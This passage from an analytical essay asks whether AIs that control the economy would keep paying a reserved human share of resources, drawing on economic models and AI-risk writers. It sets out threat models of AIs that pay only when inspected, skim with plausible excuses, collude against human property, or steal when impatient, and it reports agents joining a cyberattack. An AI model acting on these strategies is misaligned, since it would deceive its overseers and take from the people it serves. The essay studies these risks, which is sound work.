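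Neither van der Weij and colleagues nor Højmark and colleagues tested whether an AI would give tribute to humans. Their models didn't own resources, compete for them or build successors, and humans designed the training. The experiments concern domesticated selection and provide no direct evidence about what AIs would do once humans were no longer in charge.

Any attempt to select for AIs that deliver the human share would increasingly produce AIs that deliver it only when inspected. Suppose AIs build only successors that deliver their part of the 100 units reserved for humans under inspection. An AI that cares about humans will pass, and so will one that cares only about passing. The second kind can keep everything between inspections, so it will grow slightly faster and become more common.

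### Whether competition could produce kindness

Competition might also create concern for others. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued this in a December 2025 talk in San Diego, published as *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, in response to the fear that trillions of competing AIs would lose every value except a drive to multiply. Plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, in an ocean that is much the same everywhere, but no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes very common, others gain by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks.

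Human values came out of harsh competition too. A group that cooperates can beat individuals who fight one another, so evolution favoured affection, friendship and anger at cheats. Millidge thinks AIs could cooperate even more easily than humans, since they could share thoughts directly, inspect each other's minds and remember a betrayal for ever. When competition relaxes, Millidge expects values to drift at random, mostly towards things nobody would admire.

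However, diversity among AIs might not help those that pay humans. An AI that specialised in mining asteroids could survive alongside AIs that did other work, but if it gave part of its income to humans, it would still have to compete with asteroid miners that gave them nothing.

Millidge also lists conditions for values like ours to evolve, including roughly equal power, gains from trade, and repeated dealings between parties that remember each other. Humans living on 100 units in an economy of 1 million would fail the first and perhaps the second. AIs could meet all the conditions among themselves, and become honest and loyal to one another, without including humans. Several commenters on the talk made this objection. One compared such AIs to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said that a world of nothing but corporations would be dead. Another pointed to how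 humans have treated other species. Someone defending the talk granted that cooperation might be common in nature and still not involve humans.

Another commenter objects that evolution gave humans attachments that last even after a friendship stops being useful, while AIs able to plan strategically would need only to recognize that cooperation benefits them. Such AIs would readily stop cooperating when it no longer did. Millidge partly agrees, arguing that humans follow simple rules such as "do not steal" because they can't calculate the consequences of every theft, whereas AIs with enough computing power might calculate them every time.

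The commenter's distinction matters a great deal for the human share. AIs that cooperate only while it is useful would respect the compact as long as humans, or someone acting for them, could reward or punish them. Values that evolved through competition would help humans most if AIs applied them beyond the partners who made those values useful, as people sometimes extend kindness to animals. Such kindness might not protect the human share, since people who are kind to dogs have also taken most of the land where wolves used to live.

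### Copying goals exactly

Unlike animals, AIs could perhaps decide what their offspring will want. Faulty inheritance, which removed a thousand times as many payers as selection did in the example above, might then almost disappear. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the most thorough case for this in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AI as capable as humans would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly, and to build institutions that pursue them for millions and plausibly trillions of years.

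Computers already store information in several copies and repair any copy that differs from the rest. If an AI kept nine copies of its goals, and each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption between checks, a majority would be corrupted at once only about once in 8 trillion checks. An AI could also store its entire original mind. It could then run the original and ask it about questions its goals didn't clearly settle, such as whether uploads count as human.

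Exact copying would preserve a good compact and a bad one equally well. If the AIs initially in power meant to give humans 100 units forever, humans might receive 100 units for as long as the AIs lasted, but if those AIs meant to give only 10, later generations would not give more.

Copying also preserves what an AI wants only as long as its design stays the same. A more capable successor with a new design can't be an exact copy, so the old AI has to make sure that a probably cleverer mind wants the same things. Humans have not solved this problem for the AIs they build. AIs might be much better at it, but they would have to succeed at every major redesign.

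Distance makes it harder for an AI to keep its descendants' goals from changing. Millidge points out that a probe in a galaxy billions of light years away could exchange only a few thoughts with its maker over billions of years, and its goals might change in the meantime. An AI that expected this might decide not to send the probe, so the AIs that did send probes would include more of those that didn't mind what their descendants turned into. Even without such distances, Millidge expects large groups of cooperating AI minds to suffer from something like cancer, in which one member starts copying itself at the expense of the rest.

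Where AIs vary and compete, their values could drift across the population even if each AI were copied perfectly. Perfect copying sets m to zero in Price's formula but leaves s unchanged. If 1 per cent of AIs gave nothing at the start, their successors would also give nothing and would still outgrow the payers, though very slowly if the tribute was small. Selection would end only if every AI was a payer, or if something stopped non-payers from growing faster. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe the second case. They imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up an institution strong enough to defend itself against any outsider.

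AIs in a race might not copy their goals carefully even if they knew how. If the economy doubles every year, an AI that spends three extra years checking its successor will fall behind a careless rival by a factor of eight. Selection would then favour AIs that built successors quickly and accepted some risk to their goals.

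## Whether rival AIs would defend the human share

An AI that gives humans nothing can outgrow its rivals only if they let it. The rivals might step in even if they cared nothing about humans, because they would own property too and would want to keep the rules that protect owners.

Hanson made an early version of this argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), after a workshop where about two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values. Hanson argued that law mattered more. People choosing a country to retire to look for company they like, low prices and little crime, rather than studying how its citizens answer surveys about values. Once robots were vastly more capable than humans, humans would be in much the same position as retirees, with few skills to sell and mainly needing robots to respect their property. Hanson thought humans could have a long and prosperous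 future if robots used the same law among themselves as they used with humans. *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* adds that robots should gain power gradually and peacefully, obeying that law at every step.

Katja Grace, who at first found Hanson's claim unlikely, explains in *Might law save us from uncaring AI* why powerful robots might keep to the law. Without law, the strongest coalition takes what it likes, and everyone suffers from the fighting. Grace describes law as a commitment by nearly everyone to side with the victim in any smaller conflict. A group that wants to rob a minority must then recruit a majority in secret, and everyone it approaches risks punishment just for keeping quiet. Some of the robbers could also become victims later, because one successful robbery would lead people to expect others to join the next, making it easier to organise.

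Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* builds on similar reasoning. Non-federal property in Alaska is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because seizing everything in Alaska would make all other owners wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they earn have little reason to work or invest. The security of property is therefore a focal point, a solution people choose because each expects the others to choose it.

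According to Assadi, this would protect even humans who lived entirely on their investments. It also wouldn't require AIs to share a human instinct for ownership, which Assadi doubts exists. Many hunter-gatherers expected a successful hunter to hand over his kill, and they ridiculed, shunned and sometimes murdered those who refused. If property rights grew out of the need to coordinate, AIs with quite alien goals could have the same reason to keep them.

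### Peace through trade

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) also proposes property rights for AIs, but its argument works only if humans have something to sell. Under current law, companies own their AIs and can switch off or retrain any whose goals they dislike. An AI with goals of its own therefore has reason to resist, and humans have reason to act before it can. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by trying to disable the other, regardless of what the other does, although both would be better off if neither did.

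Small contracts between humans and AIs could help keep the peace, though a contract not to attack wouldn't, because if one side destroyed the other, the victim couldn't sue. Humans might, for instance, offer computing power in exchange for a cure for a deadly cancer. Both sides would gain a little from each trade, and the prospect of billions of future trades could be worth more to them than victory. Salib and Goldstein think such trade will last longer than many people expect, because comparative advantage could make humans worth hiring even if AIs were better at every job.

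Yudkowsky's objection about sunlight also applies here, since trade protects humans only while it is worth more to AIs than the resources humans use. People living on a protected share might have nothing worth 100 units a year to sell.

Salib and Goldstein also explain why some rights would not keep the peace. They object to a right for AIs not to be shut down arbitrarily because humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable. Such a right also helps one side only at the other's expense. A share for humans who offer nothing in return has the same weaknesses, since AIs couldn't credibly promise to honour it and it would help humans only at the AIs' expense.

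Trade also does little to stop AIs from taking small amounts from humans. An AI that profits from dealing with humans has good reason not to destroy them, but it can deliver 99 of the 100 units it owes and keep trading.

In Assadi's version, AIs leave human property alone even if humans aren't useful, because seizing it would disrupt the AIs' dealings with one another. But this works only if AIs see what happens to humans as a warning about what could happen to AIs.

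### Whether AIs would fear being next

In the AXRP interview, Daniel Filan doubted that rival AIs would defend the human share. Alaskans own guns and could put up a fight, and other Americans can easily imagine being in their place. Humans in a fully automated economy, by contrast, would produce nothing that AIs needed. AIs could decide that only those who still did useful work would keep their property, and then no working AI would have to worry that what happened to humans would happen to it.

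Assadi replied by imagining three grades of AI doing different jobs. The A AIs are the weakest, though still more capable than humans, the B AIs are better, and the C AIs are the best. As AIs keep improving, the A AIs will eventually become as useless as humans, but they will still own what they saved while working. A rule that lets others take the property of the useless would hurt anyone who expects to retire, so the A AIs should oppose it while they still have jobs.

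The reply depends on progress continuing, or at least on AIs expecting it to. Filan suggested that engineers might one day run out of improvements, leaving a top grade of AI that never becomes obsolete. Assadi thought changing fashions could still put such an AI out of work. An AI might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading itself, and Assadi asked why humans couldn't do the same. Filan answered that designers can make AIs easy to upgrade, whereas human brains didn't evolve to be. That seems right for biological humans, and it weakens the argument, because AIs that expect to stay useful through upgrades have less reason to defend owners who can't.

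But even an AI that would never become obsolete might have to deal with others that would. Filan and Assadi discussed a case in which the best AIs do 60 per cent of the work, weaker AIs do 40 per cent and humans do none. If the best AIs seized human property, the weaker ones might go on strike or demand higher pay. In an economy of 1 million units, the best AIs would gain 100 units a year from the seizure. If the weaker AIs' pay matched their share of the work, they would earn about 400,000 units, and a pay rise of 0.025 per cent would cancel the gain.

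Filan pointed out that the best AIs could take the weaker AIs' computers too and run more copies of themselves on them. Human conquerors can't do this, so conquest might tempt AIs more than it tempts people. Assadi replied that computers are easier to wreck than land, so the weaker AIs could threaten to destroy themselves and leave nothing worth stealing. Assadi added that small, cheap AIs might always be best for simple, repetitive work, in which case anyone who got rid of them would soon have to build more. The threat of self-destruction works only if the owners of valuable computers can't protect them, which Filan thought was an open question. The point about cheap AIs is more convincing because it doesn't depend on security.

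Filan objected that if fear of being next were as powerful as Assadi suggests, humans might stop killing pigs in case AIs learned from the example. Assadi replied that animals don't themselves observe any rule against killing. Assadi added that most people have never thought about how AIs might treat them, whereas AIs would certainly know that more capable AIs were coming. However, people who work on AI risk have thought a great deal about how AIs might treat humans, and Filan's impression was that most of them still eat meat.

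### A line between humans and AIs

Some critics of Assadi's view expect AIs to avoid the problem of retirement by protecting the property of every AI, working or not, and nobody else's. AIs might well want secure property for the same reasons that states want secure borders, but they would not have to include humans in the arrangement. An AI that saw humans lose everything would not expect to be next, because the arrangement would still protect it after it became obsolete.

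Grace identified the same weakness. If society is split cleanly into two sides, each member of the stronger one can expect the rest to join an attack, so nobody has much reason to fear punishment. The attack also looks like a special case, because once the AIs had robbed the humans, there might be no equally obvious group to rob next. Grace therefore hoped for many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, with trade and friendship between them, and thought separate laws for humans and robots would be a terrible idea.

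A compact that reserves 100 units for humans because they are human distinguishes them very clearly from AIs. Humans who owned land and company shares under the same law as AIs would be harder to single out. But they would also be free to sell, and better-informed AIs could persuade them to sign away everything they own.

Assadi doubts that AIs would unite against humans. The world can be divided into groups in countless ways, most of which never lead to war, and AIs might feel more loyalty to a company or country that included both humans and AIs. Assadi also expects AIs to spend a long time working alongside humans, better at some jobs and worse at others, so their savings would depend on the old property system by the time human labour became worthless. In Assadi's view, the surest way to unite AIs against humans would be to deny them rights. Slave revolts have sometimes ended in indiscriminate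 killing, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the deaths of the remaining French.

AIs could also become so much better at working together that they would form a property system humans couldn't join. Assadi compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on the beach. He may never understand Amazon's contracts and software, but Amazon doesn't take his stall. Filan thought humans might lack some entire form of cooperation, as ants lack language. Assadi answered that some AIs would probably lack it too, and they would have reason to side with humans. The Amazon comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because Amazon answers to courts and police that it doesn't control, whereas a majority of AIs might answer to nobody.

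Assadi also points out that rational parties often fail to reach agreements because they hide information from one another and can't guarantee their own future behavior. AIs might jointly build a "treaty bot", an AI that enforces a deal between them, but one party could secretly give it a back door. These difficulties would hinder a detailed plot against humans. They matter less if AIs expect one another to ignore human claims, because that expectation can serve as a focal point, which lets them coordinate without negotiating.

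In *Dos Capital*, a reply to Trammell and Patel, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that if humans aren't losing their wealth fast enough, AIs will at some point coordinate against human property while still respecting each other's. He says this has often happened to groups with a lot of wealth and little power. England's monasteries are an example. Henry VIII closed all of them between 1536 and 1540 and sold much of their land. The buyers probably wouldn't have paid for it if they had expected the king to take their land next.

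Mowshowitz's prediction is most worrying if humans still own a large part of the economy. If AIs would take human property only when the gain was large, they might take half of all capital but probably not 100 units out of 1 million. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property without needing to fight humans for it, because they will earn more and invest their earnings. If so, dilution might protect what humans have left, since AIs would have less and less to gain by taking it.

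AIs might be able to erode the human share without singling humans out, by voting for a high land tax that applied equally to every owner. Suppose AIs earn 10 per cent a year on the value of their land and humans earn 2 per cent. A 5 per cent annual tax on that value still leaves AIs with a profit, but humans have to sell about 3 per cent of their land each year to pay it, and they lose half in 23 years. The tax would give working AIs no reason to fear for their own property. Those planning to retire might object, as Assadi's argument predicts, but only if they expected to live on idle land instead of lending their savings to more productive AIs.

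### Whether a small loss would frighten anyone

Assadi's main historical evidence is war communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt between 1918 and 1921 to abolish private trade and take over industry without compensation. According to Assadi's figures on AXRP, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures can't have caused all of this, but Lenin abandoned the policy within a few years.

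This is good evidence that taking everything can ruin an economy, but very little evidence about the effect of taking 1 per cent. Assadi notes that the Soviet Union later allowed limited property rights, and that modern China combines extensive public ownership with fierce capitalism. AIs that studied these cases could reasonably conclude that an economy can survive a lot of interference with property. If a change in federal law reduced the value of property in Alaska by 1 per cent, or $10 billion, Alaskans would be furious, but people in Ohio would probably keep investing.

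Even a very slight fear among AIs that their own property would be seized next would be enough to protect humans from losing everything at once. Suppose ten equal AIs own almost the whole economy, about 100,000 units each, and could divide the human share between them, each gaining 10 units a year. An AI would be better off refusing to join if the seizure raised its chance of later losing all its own property by more than one in ten thousand.

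If the AIs took only 1 unit, each would gain a tenth of a unit, and a risk of one in a million would cancel that gain. Both figures are a hundredth of those for a complete seizure, so taking slices is more attractive than taking everything only if other owners' fear shrinks faster than the slice. It probably would, because if one unit failed to arrive and the AIs blamed a power cut, other owners would likely feel far less than a hundredth of the alarm that a complete seizure would cause, and they might feel none.

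Grace looked for evidence in how societies treat people whom the majority wouldn't mind robbing, such as criminals, some foreigners and hated minorities. Grace hadn't studied this extensively, but had the impression that the law usually leaves them much better off than they would be without it. The majority can still "subtly steal from minorities under the guise of justice", however. Humans under AI law might similarly be safe from outright robbery but still lose a little at a time.

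Assadi mostly has larger disasters in mind. On AXRP, Assadi estimated the risk of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't. A fall in the human share from 100 units to 50 wouldn't count as extinction or enslavement.

### Who would bear the cost of punishment

Suppose the other AIs notice that one of them has taken a unit from humans, and they all want to discourage it from doing so again. Some of them have to act as guarantors, meaning parties strong enough to punish encroachment and expected to do so on humans' behalf. Say there are ten possible guarantors, an embargo would use up 5 units in total, and each guarantor would gain 1 unit from having safer property afterwards. Together they would gain 10 units, so the embargo is worth imposing, but no AI would give up 5 units alone to gain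 1. Even if they agreed to give up half a unit each, each would still prefer that the other nine impose the embargo without its contribution.

States in a federation have the same problem when they pay for a common defence. De Figueiredo and Weingast (1997), in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, use a model in which each of n states either contributes 1 unit a year or contributes nothing. Every unit contributed produces b units of benefit, which all the states share equally. If b is more than 1 but less than n, everyone gains when all contribute, but each state would gain more in that year by keeping its unit. Suppose they all contribute until one fails to, after which none ever contributes again. If they value next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, and bδ is below 1, the largest group that can keep cooperating is

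n = b(1 − δ)/(1 − bδ).

With δ at 0.95, cooperation can last among at most four states if the benefit b is 1.04, and at most 21 if b is 1.05. If b is 1.06, bδ is above 1 and there is no limit. Greater patience also raises the limit. With δ at 0.99, a b of 1.02 would be enough for a group of any size. Very patient AIs might therefore be much better than human governments at sharing the burden of defence.

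But patience can't make up for a benefit that is too small. Each state in a federation helps to defend its own territory, whereas an AI that doesn't care about humans gains from defending them only if doing so makes its own property safer. If a missing unit threatens nobody else, b is below 1 and the AIs would be better off doing nothing. They would also need to be able to identify any AI that didn't contribute, and be willing to punish it by ending their cooperation with it over a very small loss to a third party.

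One guarantor with an unusually strong interest in protecting humans could solve the problem on its own. In the embargo example, an AI that valued protecting humans at 6 units would give up the 5 units even if nobody else helped. Alternatively, the AIs could create a central authority to collect contributions and punish shirkers, as federations do. De Figueiredo and Weingast warn that an authority strong enough to discipline its members is also better able to take from them.

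### Agreeing on what counts as a violation

Guarantors who are willing to help still need to act at the same time. Weingast's (1997) *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* treats the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem. Officials respect limits on their power only if it is in their interest, which depends on whether citizens will unite against officials who overstep those limits. Citizens differ in ways that make it hard to agree on the limits unless something helps them coordinate.

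Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, illustrate the difficulty with a model of a seller and two buyers. The seller can cheat either buyer, and only a boycott by both is enough to deter this. Boycotting is costly, so neither buyer wants to do it alone, and each has a private opinion about what counts as cheating. To act together, they need a public institution that rules on whether the seller has cheated, and each must know that the other follows its rulings. The rulings must also match each buyer's own opinion often enough to make the boycotts worthwhile.

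The English Bill of Rights did something like this after Parliament deposed James II. By setting out what the crown could not do, it helped citizens "recognize, agree, and act" when a king broke the rules, in the words of PolicyEd's *Why Do Some Democracies Survive While Others Fail?* (2022).

Suppose an AI delivers 97 of the 100 units it owes humans and blames a solar storm. One guarantor suspects a breach. Another thinks the storm is a fair excuse. A third counts uploads as human and calculates that humans received more than the compact promised. Each of them might join an embargo if it expected the others to, but none will start one alone. The AI that kept the 3 units only has to leave each guarantor unsure how the others see the shortfall, even if it convinces none of them that its excuse is true. Unlike an open breach, encroachment creates this doubt, so it is hard to punish even when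 several powerful AIs would like to punish it.

A common set of definitions would help, but it might not cover humans. Hadfield and Weingast note that the rules have to protect only those whose help is essential for enforcement. Both buyers are essential in their model, so neither can be left out. Humans with 100 units in an economy of 1 million might add nothing to a boycott. AIs could then have clear, stable law among themselves while leaving human claims vague or deciding them slowly, and no AI would have reason to stop cooperating.

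Hanson's condition that robots use one law for everyone matters most here. If human claims went to the same courts as disputes between AIs, and those courts used the same definitions for both, a judge who let an AI count 97 units as 100 would cast doubt on every AI contract that promised a delivery. Other AIs would then have their own reasons to object, even if humans lost only 3 units. But judges can rule that a case is special and sets no precedent, and they could easily do so with human claims that rested on a compact that applied only to humans.

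## Whether one dominant AI or many would erode the share faster

Each additional AI could both help protect the human share and take part of it. Small takings, reinterpretation and selection all work differently under one dominant AI than among many rivals, and having more AIs can slow one of these processes while speeding up another.

### How one taking could lead to more

The chain reaction that Filan worried about on AXRP becomes more likely as the number of AIs grows. If each of n AIs independently has Filan's 0.5 per cent chance of expropriating humans, the chance that at least one of them starts is

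1 − 0.995ⁿ.

That comes to 0.5 per cent for one dominant AI, about 10 per cent for 20 AIs, 63 per cent for 200 and more than 99 per cent for 1,000.

Filan didn't say what period the 0.5 per cent covers. If it is per decade, the chance for a dominant AI that reconsidered the question every decade would also reach 63 per cent, but only after 2,000 years. The AI could avoid this by settling its goals once and copying them exactly from then on.

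AIs trained in similar ways would probably not decide independently whether to expropriate humans. If all 200 were copies of one model and always made the same choice, they would be no more likely to start than a single AI, but they would all start together and nobody would be left to stop them. A case in between is more realistic. Suppose there is a one in 20 chance that a flaw in the AIs' common training makes each of them 10 per cent likely to expropriate humans, and that otherwise none of them would. Each AI's overall chance is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance that at least one of the 200 starts is 5 per cent, compared with 63 per cent if they decided independently. If the flaw exists, though, about 20 of them will start, and the others will have to deal with all of those instead of just one.

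How far a chain reaction spreads depends on how many imitators each taking produces. If each taking raises every other AI's chance of doing the same by 0.4 percentage points, a taking among 200 AIs prompts an average of 0.8 more, and the chain ends after about five takings in all. With 500 AIs, each taking prompts an average of two more, and the chain could spread to most of them.

If AIs policed one another, as Assadi suggested, they wouldn't have to catch every thief. Among the 500 AIs, discouraging three in five imitators would bring the average back down to 0.8, and the chain would again stop at about five. A larger number of AIs also provides more potential police, although each has more reason to leave the work to others.

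Filan's objection that the United States could hardly have policed its own president suggests that relative strength matters more than numbers. If ten AIs are equally powerful, nine can restrain the other one. But if one AI holds 60 per cent of all power and starts taking things, the others may not be able to stop it, however many there are.

Policing also works best against an open breach. When an AI makes an excuse for a small shortfall, the others may not consider it a breach but still notice that the excuse worked. Suppose ten AIs each owe humans 10 of the 100 units, and one gets away with delivering 9.9. If the other nine copy it, humans lose a whole unit, though each AI has kept only 0.1. The same thing can happen the next year, starting from 9.9. The norm can weaken steadily without ever collapsing, and humans would have to confront ten AIs over ten separate excuses.

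Misconduct spread quickly among AIs in one recent case, but the case is very little evidence of how rivals with property to lose would behave. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an inquiry for the AI evaluator METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that over 90 per cent of 533 AI agents active on an unauthorised message board soon joined a cyberattack. However, the agents shared an aim, and one OpenAI model was the main one involved.

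### When humans can move to a rival

Rival AIs could also protect humans by giving them somewhere else to go. The economist Henry Thompson models this in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*. In the model, an AI that does not value human welfare wants zinc that humans own, and it is too strong to be punished. But equally strong AIs control the neighbouring areas, and humans can move part of their zinc production there.

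In each period the AI chooses whether to trade, steal or skim. If it trades, it pays the market price and gains E. If it steals, it takes everything and gains S. If it skims, it takes less, gains T and leaves humans enough that they prefer to stay. Humans respond to theft by leaving for good, and from then on the AI gains only s per period from what remains. Thompson assumes that S is the largest gain, followed by T, s and E.

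The AI therefore never trades, because even what it can take after humans have left is worth more to it than an honest purchase. It compares the value of stealing,

S + δs/(1 − δ),

with the value of skimming for ever,

T/(1 − δ),

where δ is what next period's income is worth to it as a fraction of this period's. Skimming is at least as good when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The right-hand side is the extra amount the AI could gain today by stealing. The left-hand side grows with the AI's patience and with how much income it would lose if humans fled.

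If S is 10, T is 6 and s is 4, the AI skims when δ is at least 4/6, or about 0.67. At a δ of 0.5, stealing is worth 14 and skimming 12, so the AI steals. At 0.9, stealing is worth 46 and skimming 60, so it skims.

The threshold depends heavily on how much humans can take with them. If they can move everything, s is zero and the AI skims at any δ above 0.4. If they must leave most behind and s is 5.5, the threshold rises to 0.89. Once s reaches 6, the AI steals no matter how patient it is, because it gets as much from the people who can't leave as it would by skimming.

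Thompson describes a "market for theft" in which AIs compete for humans by taking less from them. Even the best outcome in this model is permanent skimming. Someone who owned 100 units might lose 6 every year and put up with it because moving would be worse. The loss is steady and does not build up, so the model does not by itself predict that the share will keep shrinking.

The human share could shrink if leaving became harder. In the model, humans tolerate an AI's skimming only while they lose less to it than they would by moving to a rival, so an AI that made moving harder could take more. It might charge an exit fee, or supply people with machines that don't work anywhere else. Each restriction might look like an ordinary business decision. Rivals could respond by making it easier to move to them, unless they preferred to collude. Thompson treats colluding AIs as a single AI.

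Thompson expects AIs to be patient because they can keep backups and have no natural lifespan. But competition could make an AI less patient, because a rival might replace it. Suppose an AI that was certain to survive would have a δ of 0.99. If a rival has a one in three chance of displacing it each year, its δ falls to 0.66, just below the threshold, and it steals. So although competition lets humans switch to another AI, it can also give their current AI a reason to take everything while it can.

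Fast growth has a similar effect, even on an AI that expects to live for ever. If it can double its resources in a year by reinvesting them, a unit today is worth two units next year, so its δ is 0.5. With the numbers above, it would steal now and use the proceeds to grow. It would prefer skimming only once its growth slowed to 50 per cent a year or less. A dominant AI still growing quickly would have the same reason to steal.

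The model also assumes that humans produce something an AI wants and can move it elsewhere. Some resources, such as the sunlight that falls on Earth, can't be moved. If humans live on tribute, an AI gains when they leave. An AI that pays 100 units a year to the people in its territory would save that much if they all went to a rival, so it would have a reason to treat them badly. The rival would have no reason to welcome them unless it cared about them. In that case, being able to leave protects only people who own something useful and movable, such as savings or computers they can lease to the AI offering the best terms.

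Having many AIs can also be worse than having one. Thompson considers a world in which many AIs have weak claims to the same human property and each expects only one chance to take it. If ten AIs can reach the same store of zinc, whatever one leaves behind will mostly go to the other nine.

Humans could respond by producing only enough to live on. An AI that wanted more would have to pay in advance, because it can't steal zinc that nobody has mined yet. It would agree if

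β ≥ I/E,

where β is what a later delivery is worth to it as a fraction of an immediate one, E is its gain from trade, and I is its gain from ignoring humans and using its effort elsewhere. If trade is worth 6 and ignoring humans is worth 3, it pays whenever β is at least 0.5. Otherwise it leaves humans alone, and they live at subsistence level. Threatening to produce less would not protect land or sunlight, since these exist whether humans work or not.

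Thompson concludes that unrestrained theft requires three failures at once: humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI is impatient. This result is encouraging about the risk of losing everything, but less so about gradual loss, because a patient AI that skims for a million years counts as a success in this model.

### What would restrain a dominant AI

Thompson also models a dominant AI, drawing on the economist Mancur Olson's work on predatory governments. Humans cannot leave, but if the AI takes everything, they lose their reason to produce. A patient AI therefore taxes them but leaves enough to keep them working. The condition is the same as before, so with the same numbers the threshold is again about 0.67. The AI might limit its own powers, for example by fixing its tax rate in advance, if this encouraged humans to produce more.

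Humans would still usually do worse under one dominant AI than under rivals competing for them. If a local AI steals, humans lose everything once and then smaller amounts each year under its neighbour, whereas a dominant AI that steals takes everything they produce every year. A dominant AI can also tax more heavily. Suppose humans produce 100 units untaxed and one unit less for each percentage point of tax. The AI collects the most revenue at a 50 per cent rate, which leaves humans with 25 units. If they could instead move to an untaxed area by giving up a tenth of their income, their local AI could tax them at only about 10 per cent, and they would keep 81 units.

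If humans produce nothing that the AI wants, all this restraint disappears and the share depends entirely on the AI's goals. Assadi accepted on AXRP that property rights would be a poor defence against a single AI that went quickly from not very capable to almost godlike. It could do everything it needed by itself, so it would have no reason to protect anyone else's property. Much of the risk that Assadi still saw in a world where AIs had rights came from this possibility. One AI rising slowly, or 20 rising quickly, seemed less dangerous to Assadi than one rising quickly, but Assadi didn't know which of the first two would be worse.

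But if a dominant AI does want humans to keep their share, having no rivals makes it easier to protect. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) argued in *The Future of Human Evolution* that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could halt harmful evolution. He worried that beings who spend time on friendship, art and play could lose out to others who only work and multiply. AIs that give up resources for humans would face the same kind of competition.

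A power that protected the weaker competitors inside its borders would grow more slowly than powers that did not. Selection would therefore continue among the powers themselves, and the protective ones would eventually lose ground or give up their policy. Some might give it up early because they expected to lose ground. A singleton has no outside competitors, so it can tax the efficient, subsidise those it wants to keep and ban the most dangerous kinds of AI without falling behind.

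How much a dominant AI would help protect the human share depends on how much the share slows AIs down. If AIs paid a tribute of one ten-thousandth of their income, the loss that a dominant AI would prevent would take more than 100,000 years. But if payers had to stop expanding to keep Earth habitable, non-payers could take over within about a decade. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for the early years, when people would also have the least evidence about what a dominant AI would do once nobody could stop it.

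Humans might get the same protection without a single ruler. Bostrom's definition covers a stable alliance of leading powers, and even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. If every AI had to give up the same fraction of its income for humans, none would fall behind by contributing, and selection against those that contribute would stop. Ten AIs of equal strength could remain rivals in everything else. But they would have to agree to this arrangement and enforce it, which is difficult if each can gain by quietly giving less.

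A dominant AI wouldn't be completely free of competition either. Bostrom points out that a singleton must prevent challengers from arising within it. If a dominant AI left most of its work to millions of subordinate AIs and promoted those that met their targets, a subordinate that trimmed the human share a little might do better than one that didn't. Thompson mentions an argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI might decide not to seize all resources because it couldn't control the other AIs it would need for the job. An AI with perfect control over its subordinates would have neither problem.

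A dominant AI could also make its mistakes permanent. Bostrom warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) adds that singletons could be good, bad or neutral, so people can predict little from the existence of a single power until they know what it wants.

The same is true of how it interprets the compact. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that an AI will sincerely conclude that it owes biological humans nothing, because their uploaded copies satisfy the compact. If a dominant AI concludes this, biological humans lose all 100 units. If ten AIs each owe 10 units and decide independently, the chance that at least one reaches this conclusion is about 40 per cent, but each AI that does so removes only 10 units. The average loss is 5 units in both cases.

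With many AIs, the others might then reject the new interpretation and make up the missing units, or they might adopt it themselves because it saves them 10 units each. With one dominant AI, nobody outside could correct the error, but no rivals would be searching for a less demanding interpretation to copy.

### One payer or no thieves

The human share is so small that one willing AI could provide all of it. If ten equal AIs owned almost the whole economy, any one of them could supply 100 units a year by giving up a thousandth of its income. If Earth's sunlight passed through another AI's territory, the willing AI could pay that neighbour to leave a gap. The neighbour would lose almost nothing, so a modest payment should be enough.

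The neighbour might demand much more if it knew how much the payer cared. It could threaten to block the sunlight, and the payer could not make an equally serious threat in return, because the neighbour is an AI that cares about nothing on Earth. Paying once might also invite further demands. The payer would then need some other way to hurt its neighbour, or allies willing to help.

An AI that wanted to protect humans might find allies among AIs that cared nothing for them. Bostrom expects alliances to shift during a struggle over resources, and sees no reason for the struggle to pit one kind of agent neatly against the other. If advanced AIs could bind themselves permanently to an alliance, perhaps by letting others inspect their minds, the winners might include some that wanted to protect humans. Those AIs could ask for a guaranteed human share while the alliance was forming and still needed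 their support. Bostrom calls this a costly and risky detour, and humans might not survive the fighting.

A willing payer helps only if no other AI destroys or takes what it provides. Suppose each AI has a 30 per cent chance of being willing to pay for the whole share, a 0.5 per cent chance of being a thief that ruins it, and otherwise leaves humans alone as long as somebody else pays for them. If there is only one AI, humans keep their share 30 per cent of the time. With n independent AIs, they keep it if there is at least one payer and no thief, which has a probability of

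0.995ⁿ − 0.695ⁿ.

The humans' chance rises to about 93 per cent with 12 AIs, then falls to 37 per cent with 200. If each AI has a 5 per cent chance of being a thief, humans do best with six AIs, which give them a 66 per cent chance. With 24 or more, they would do worse than with a single AI.

These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate why a few AIs might be safer than one or hundreds. A few make a payer likely without making a thief almost certain. The calculation treats AIs as independent, so it exaggerates the advantage of having more AIs if they come from similar training. It also leaves out policing, which could make a large number of AIs much safer by stopping thieves before they ruined the share.

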